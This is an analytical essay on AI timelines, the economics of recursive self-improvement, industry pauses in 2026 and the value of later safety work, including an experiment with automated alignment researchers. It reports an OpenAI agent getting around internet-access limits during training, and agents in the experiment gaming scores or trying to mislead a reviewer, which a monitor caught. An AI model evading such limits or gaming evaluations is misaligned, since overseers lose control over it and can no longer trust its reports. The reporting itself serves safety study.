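The fast case requires the feedback loop that drives an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong that loop is. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because each discovery might be harder than the last.

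In their model, an acceleration is self-sustaining if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

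The current figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that improvement came with those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9 per cent with each point. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

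Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If engineers' productivity had risen only 1.5-fold after the first ten points and fourfold after all 16, the gain over the last six would be 18 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing, though they don't estimate how fast.

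The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. Changing only that figure in the formula lowers the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the model assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

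Anthropic has published other measures of how much its models contribute to research. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. These figures come from a company assessing its own product, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. They are good evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but weak evidence of how much faster research has become.

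A loop might also speed up only part of AI research. If a training run has two equally expensive stages and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%, the whole run still costs about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate most where computers can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. If so, the reliability clock might speed up much more than the challenge clock, which depends on factories and spacecraft.

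Economic growth could still transform society even if the software loop failed. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the slower loops might take five to 20 years to do so, whereas the software loop might take a few months. The foundation's treaty would be in time for most of the five-to-20-year range.

People may not get a clear warning of which case they are in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how the effects of small improvements grow or fade from one generation of AI systems to the next. These effects can start to grow before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the effects are still fading.

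### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could also gain time by agreeing to slow AI development. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. *AI 2040* estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other verify what they were doing, so the plan needs no global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars at first, then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Companies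 would keep improving AI until the mid-2030s, then pause with systems that outperform the best human experts and are cheaper and faster than people.

Plan A therefore delays superintelligence much more than it delays transformative AI. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, far above the 30 per cent that Cotra once used as her threshold for transformative AI. Transformative AI would already have arrived, but superintelligence would still be seven or eight years away, which is longer than the five years the foundation's treaty needs.

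The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that happened, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent.

One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten thought the plan was a wish list that assumed the United States would make only good decisions. Another asked who would control the speed of AI progress, and what would stop them from keeping AI scarce for their own profit. A third thought that concentrating political power further was a terrible way to prevent its concentration. Each country would regulate its own companies, so no single body would have power over the world, but each government would still have a lot of power over its own AI industry. That could bring the power clock forward inside a country while delaying it between countries.

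Other readers worried that a slowdown would do needless harm if AI progress turned out to be slow anyway. One sceptic promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10 per cent a year or unemployment above 20 per cent. Waiting for conditions like these would avoid a pointless slowdown, but the danger might not show up in national statistics until it was too late, and an agreement would still take time to negotiate.

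### What the pauses of 2026 show

AI companies slowed down for short periods in 2026. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company then paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

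In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought even "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

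These events show that companies will interrupt valuable work when their own systems alarm them, and that their leaders will publicly support a slowdown. But a company might still not stop for years while its rivals continued. If capability doubles every four months, a company that pauses alone for two weeks falls about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. After a two-year pause, its rivals would be 64 times as capable. The companies also chose what to pause and when to restart, so these pauses don't show whether a government could enforce a longer one.

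A pause before transformative AI arrives may not lengthen the time between its arrival and a fixed outcome. If companies stop for a year and then continue as before, both come a year later. That would still help the foundation, because its treaty would take effect four years after arrival instead of five. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is mainly time to prepare, whereas most of Plan A's delay comes after AI has transformed the economy.

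Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments' first responses were discouraging. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Local opposition may slow the industry in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues note that protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

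At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures, but still considered stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he wanted the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. In that case, the delay could last only as long as the American lead, plus any time gained by slowing China down.

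## What later safety work is worth when the outcome may close early

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how long the outcome will stay open afterwards. The foundation has to choose its projects anyway, but it can estimate what a project is worth on average across the possibilities. Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, does this for a book.

### The part of a book's value that Ord leaves out

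Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, since the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't time to write another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

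Ord reaches the 80 per cent figure by assuming that the book is worthless if AI arrives first. He doesn't defend that assumption, and elsewhere in the essay he says only that plans whose benefits come after AI arrives are likely to be "significantly disrupted". If a share r of the book's value survives an early arrival, the project keeps 0.8 + 0.2r of its value. If r is one half, that is 90 per cent.

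In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he explained that he treats arrival as the deadline for solving alignment because he was forecasting AI capable of taking over the world. An alignment method that researchers finish a year later may well be useless. But people could still read a book on governing AI that year, so r should be higher for some projects than for others.

The missing term matters more to people who expect AI sooner. In a comment on Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research in less than five years. That milestone would probably come before Ord's, but if we treat them as the same, a five-year project keeps 0.5 + 0.5r of its value.

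| Share of value that survives an early arrival (r) | Value kept with a 1 in 5 chance of early arrival | Value kept with a 1 in 2 chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| A quarter | 85% | 63% |
| A half | 90% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If Ord's odds are right, the dispute about early lock-in changes the value of a five-year project by at most a fifth, unless the project would be worth more after transformative AI arrives than before. Some projects might be, such as a guide to checking treaties that AI systems have drafted, which would have few uses today and many after arrival.

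### Twenty years of work at different closing rates

How much of its value later safety work keeps depends largely on the closing rate, the chance per year after transformative AI arrives that the outcome becomes fixed, given that it is still open. In an invented example, a programme would produce 100 units of value in each of the 20 years after arrival, or 2,000 in total. Each unit is a small improvement in the chance of a good long-run future, and it counts only if it comes while the outcome is still open.

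If the closing rate is c and the risk is spread evenly through each year, the chance that the outcome is still open t years after arrival is e^(−ct). Averaging that chance over T years gives the share of its value that the programme can expect to keep:

(1 − e^(−cT)) ÷ cT

| Closing rate | Chance the outcome is open after ten years | Expected units | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 90% | 1,813 | 91% |
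| 5% a year | 61% | 1,264 | 63% |
| 10% a year | 37% | 865 | 43% |
| 20% a year | 14% | 491 | 25% |
| 50% a year | 0.7% | 200 | 10% |

(Because the risk on any day applies only if the outcome is still open that day, a rate of 50 per cent a year means a 39 per cent chance of closure in the first twelve months.)

Even at a closing rate of 50 per cent a year, the programme keeps a tenth of its value, but almost two thirds of that comes in the first two years. Being ready on time therefore matters a great deal if closure is fast. The foundation's auditors will already be at work when AI arrives in year five, but its treaty takes effect five years later. If the treaty also produced benefits for 20 years, it would keep 26 per cent of them at a closing rate of 10 per cent a year and less than 1 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent.

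It is hard to say which row is realistic, because published estimates of how long the outcome will stay open range from months to decades, and few measure exactly this. MacAskill estimates a one-third fall in variance. If we read that as a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100, it averages only about half a per cent a year, but he thinks the change could come quite suddenly.

### Why the slow cases carry most of the value

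Someone who doesn't know the closing rate has to average over several possible rates. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to close the moment AI arrives or to close at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The programme keeps none of its value in the first case and 63 per cent in the second, so it keeps about 32 per cent on average, all of it from the second case.

Immediate closure is an extreme assumption, but even without it the slow case supplies most of the programme's expected value. If closure rates of 50 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely, the programme keeps about 37 per cent of its value on average, and 86 per cent of that comes from the slow case. The slow case contributes more because the programme can go on doing good for many years before the outcome closes.

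Averaging the two rates first gives 27.5 per cent a year. At that rate the programme keeps only 18 per cent of its value, about half the correct answer. Aird described a worse error, rounding a substantial chance of early lock-in up to a certainty, which is worse because it ignores the slow case altogether.

The foundation would also learn which rate was more likely by waiting. If the outcome were still open five years after arrival, the chance that the slow rate was the true one would have risen from 50 to 90 per cent. If the treaty's negotiators could still affect the outcome then, the slow rate would probably be the true one, so they should design the treaty for it, with reviews and amendments over decades.

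None of this proves that the treaty should get the money. A programme that keeps 32 per cent of its value may still be worse than one that keeps all of it. And if the outcome is fixed within months of transformative AI arriving, a small amount of well-timed work might do more good than years of work elsewhere.

### The case for betting on an early arrival

Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points, including that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates, but he thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, the scenarios in which powerful AI comes soon. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that it is easier to aim work at a world that still looks like today's. He also thinks short timelines are riskier and that most efforts achieve more where the risk is higher. And people may think more clearly about a concrete, nearby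 problem.

He adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a plan for responding to a stolen AI model in 2027 could be revised in 2032, but a training scheme that produces its first graduates in 2032 would be of little use in 2027.

Suppose AI arrives early with probability p. A short-timeline project is worth a if that happens, and keeps a share t of its value if AI arrives late. A long-timeline project is worth b if AI arrives late, and keeps a share r if AI arrives early, as in the extension of Ord's formula. The short-timeline project is the better choice when

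a × (p + (1 − p)t) > b × ((1 − p) + pr)

The table shows how large a has to be compared with b.

| Chance of early arrival | Share of short-timeline work that stays useful (t) | Advantage needed if r is 0 | Advantage needed if r is a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 60% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 0.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |

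Under assumptions like Greenblatt's, shown in the bottom row, short-timeline work is the better choice even if it is slightly less valuable in its own scenario and late work keeps half its value. So he can be right about where most people should work even if the early lock-in objection is wrong. Under Ord's odds, short-timeline work needs an advantage to be the better choice, and a large one if little of it transfers.

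Whether the work transfers depends partly on how people do it. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that people who expect AI within two years may compromise their values to please the politicians and companies currently in charge, and may make predictions that discredit them if the two years pass uneventfully. By 2035 the government and leading companies may have changed, in which case the compromise would have been for nothing and t could even be negative.

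*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, points out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good that future would be if AI could do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On a scale that runs up to 1, one estimated 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. They were more worried about extreme concentration of power in the 2027 case, and about the growing influence of authoritarian countries in the 2045 case.

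Their figures differ by a factor of four or five, but 2035 comes out ahead of 2027 on both sets. To match it, work aimed at the 2027 scenario would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29 per cent more on one set of figures, or 54 per cent more on the other. The researchers think this is plausible for experts who can start immediately, but less so for funders, who would struggle to spend large sums well in so little time. For work that would improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, they tentatively recommend planning for around 2045. They admit that 2027 could easily have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day.

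Greenblatt finds this the most sympathetic objection to his view, but he doubts that a large share of work should go to improving the future in those other ways, or that such work achieves more if AI comes later. The disagreement affects the foundation's projects differently. An experienced alignment researcher has a good case for planning around 2027, while the treaty team, which wants governments to share power, has a better case for planning around a later date.

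All these people are comparing arrival dates, not work before arrival with work after it. A plan for what governments should do in the first year after an arrival in 2028 is both short-timeline work and post-arrival work. The leverage argument could be a reason to write it immediately, but if the early lock-in objection is right, the plan probably won't matter.

Ord told Wiblin that he accepts that short-timeline work has some special advantages, but he objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer different people to specialise in different timelines, and diminishing returns are a good reason for that. Suppose the foundation has 100 staff, a team's value grows with the square root of its size, and a short-timeline team is worth twice as much as a long-timeline team of the same size. If everyone works on short timelines, the total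 value is 20 units. If 20 people move to long timelines, it rises to 22.4. The foundation can therefore agree with Greenblatt about where most of the value lies and still keep some of its slower projects.

### What post-arrival work is for

So far the calculations have treated all post-arrival work alike, but the closing of the outcome affects work that needs an open outcome far more than other work. If the foundation's researchers want governments to adopt a better alignment method, or its negotiators want them to divide power differently, somebody must still be able to make the change. The table of closing rates applies directly to this kind of work.

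Other work helps to keep the outcome open. When auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model before the army installs it, they make a coup less likely and so lower the closing rate. In the 20-year example, lowering the rate from 10 to 5 per cent a year raises the expected total from 865 units to 1,264. Every similar programme that depends on an open outcome gains the same amount, about 400 units. If there are ten such programmes, the auditors have added roughly 4,000 units.

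The same five-point reduction does much less where closure is fast. Cutting the annual rate of closure from 50 to 45 per cent adds only 22 units per programme. The auditors would have to halve the rate to gain about 200. A critic who expects very fast closure could therefore accept that this kind of work is valuable in principle but doubt that a few auditors would change much.

The 400 units are a real gain only if people would use the extra years to improve the likely result, because an open future can still go badly. But someone unsure which outcome is best has reason to value the extra time, since an agreement to wait is usually easier to reverse than a permanent settlement.

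Other work benefits people whatever happens to the long-run future. Suppose a hegemon has fixed who will rule for the next million years but doesn't care how hospitals are run. Auditors could still stop a faulty medical AI from killing patients. The foundation could help people who have lost their jobs, or persuade the hegemon's officials to treat prisoners better. The hegemon would have to allow all of this.

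How much a programme of medical auditors is worth, compared with work on the long-run future, depends on how much weight someone gives to the far future. Suppose the auditors give people a billion extra years of good life over the next century. Another programme raises the chance of a good long-run future by one in a million, and that future would contain a million billion years of good life. If a year of life counts equally whenever it occurs, the two programmes are worth the same. Someone who counts far-future years at a tenth of that should value the auditors' programme ten times as much as the other. If the future could be a thousand times larger, someone who counts all years equally should value the other programme a thousand times as much as the auditors'.

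The early lock-in objection therefore weakens the case for later safety work most for people who care mainly about the far future. Others could accept every premise and still fund much of the safety work done after transformative AI arrives, for the same reasons they would fund safer cars or cleaner water. One project can also serve several purposes. Auditors who test a military model for hidden loyalties this year may test a medical model next year, and their reports could later shape a treaty.

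### Whether AI will do the work instead

A foundation that expected the outcome to stay open might still cancel its programmes because it expected AI to do the same work better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested how close AI had come to doing so. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and leaking private information.

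Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and an evaluator scored it on three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

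A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would score 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 57. They rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

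The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had found more than tricks for passing particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea improved safety without failing the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

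The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each problem, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. On deception, the six human ideas closed only 20 per cent of the gap on average, but according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

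In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model closed 65 per cent of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is directly relevant to plans to have each generation of AI align the next. But Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training, and the experiment measured only the ten chosen problems.

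### What the automated researchers leave to people

The agents had a score to improve because people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, AI should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. After an earlier experiment, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and trying ideas to designing good evaluations.

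Some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and an agent can't try 150 solutions if each takes a week to test. Safety research could then fall behind research on making AI more capable, where results are easier to measure.

Agents may also cheat. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some had copied the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a more capable system that tried hard to hide its cheating.

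In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why honest agents could still mislead people. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether good test results mean that a more powerful model will behave well in the world, or combining many studies into an overall estimate of risk.

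Combining studies is hard because adding more of them doesn't remove an error they all share. A vote among copies of one AI system can mislead for the same reason. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training. Training them to satisfy human reviewers may also remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

In most sciences, later experiments would reveal such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because someone could deploy a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some hope that agents could do much of the experimental work on better ways to evaluate other agents. That would help people judge AI research, though they would still have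 to decide when to trust it.

Automation reduces the value of the staff's own work more when the closing rate is low. In the 20-year example, suppose AI starts doing half of the programme's work five years after arrival. At a closing rate of 10 per cent, the staff's own share of the value falls from 43 to 31 per cent. At 50 per cent, it stays close to 10 per cent, because the outcome has usually closed before AI makes much difference. Later work gets most of its value from cases where the outcome stays open for a long time, and those cases also give AI the most time to do that work.

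Some preparation can't be left until just before powerful AI appears, or afterwards. Steven Byrnes calls work done that late "endgame safety". In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he accepts that researchers will know more by then and that some of the work can't be done earlier. But they will be in a hurry, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make a project ten times as fast. New concepts can take years to develop and longer to win acceptance. Training people now also increases the number who can help later, which is a good argument for the foundation's doctoral students even if they do most of their useful work after powerful AI arrives.

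AI could shorten some of these delays, but somebody has to assign it to the task. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined three leading developers, one of which devoted its automated researchers to safety, so a third of all automated research went to safety. If five more developers caught up and cared little about safety, the share would fall to an eighth. The commenter thought this might be a reason to want powerful AI sooner, while few companies could build it. The foundation's negotiators could instead ask governments to require every large developer to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research.
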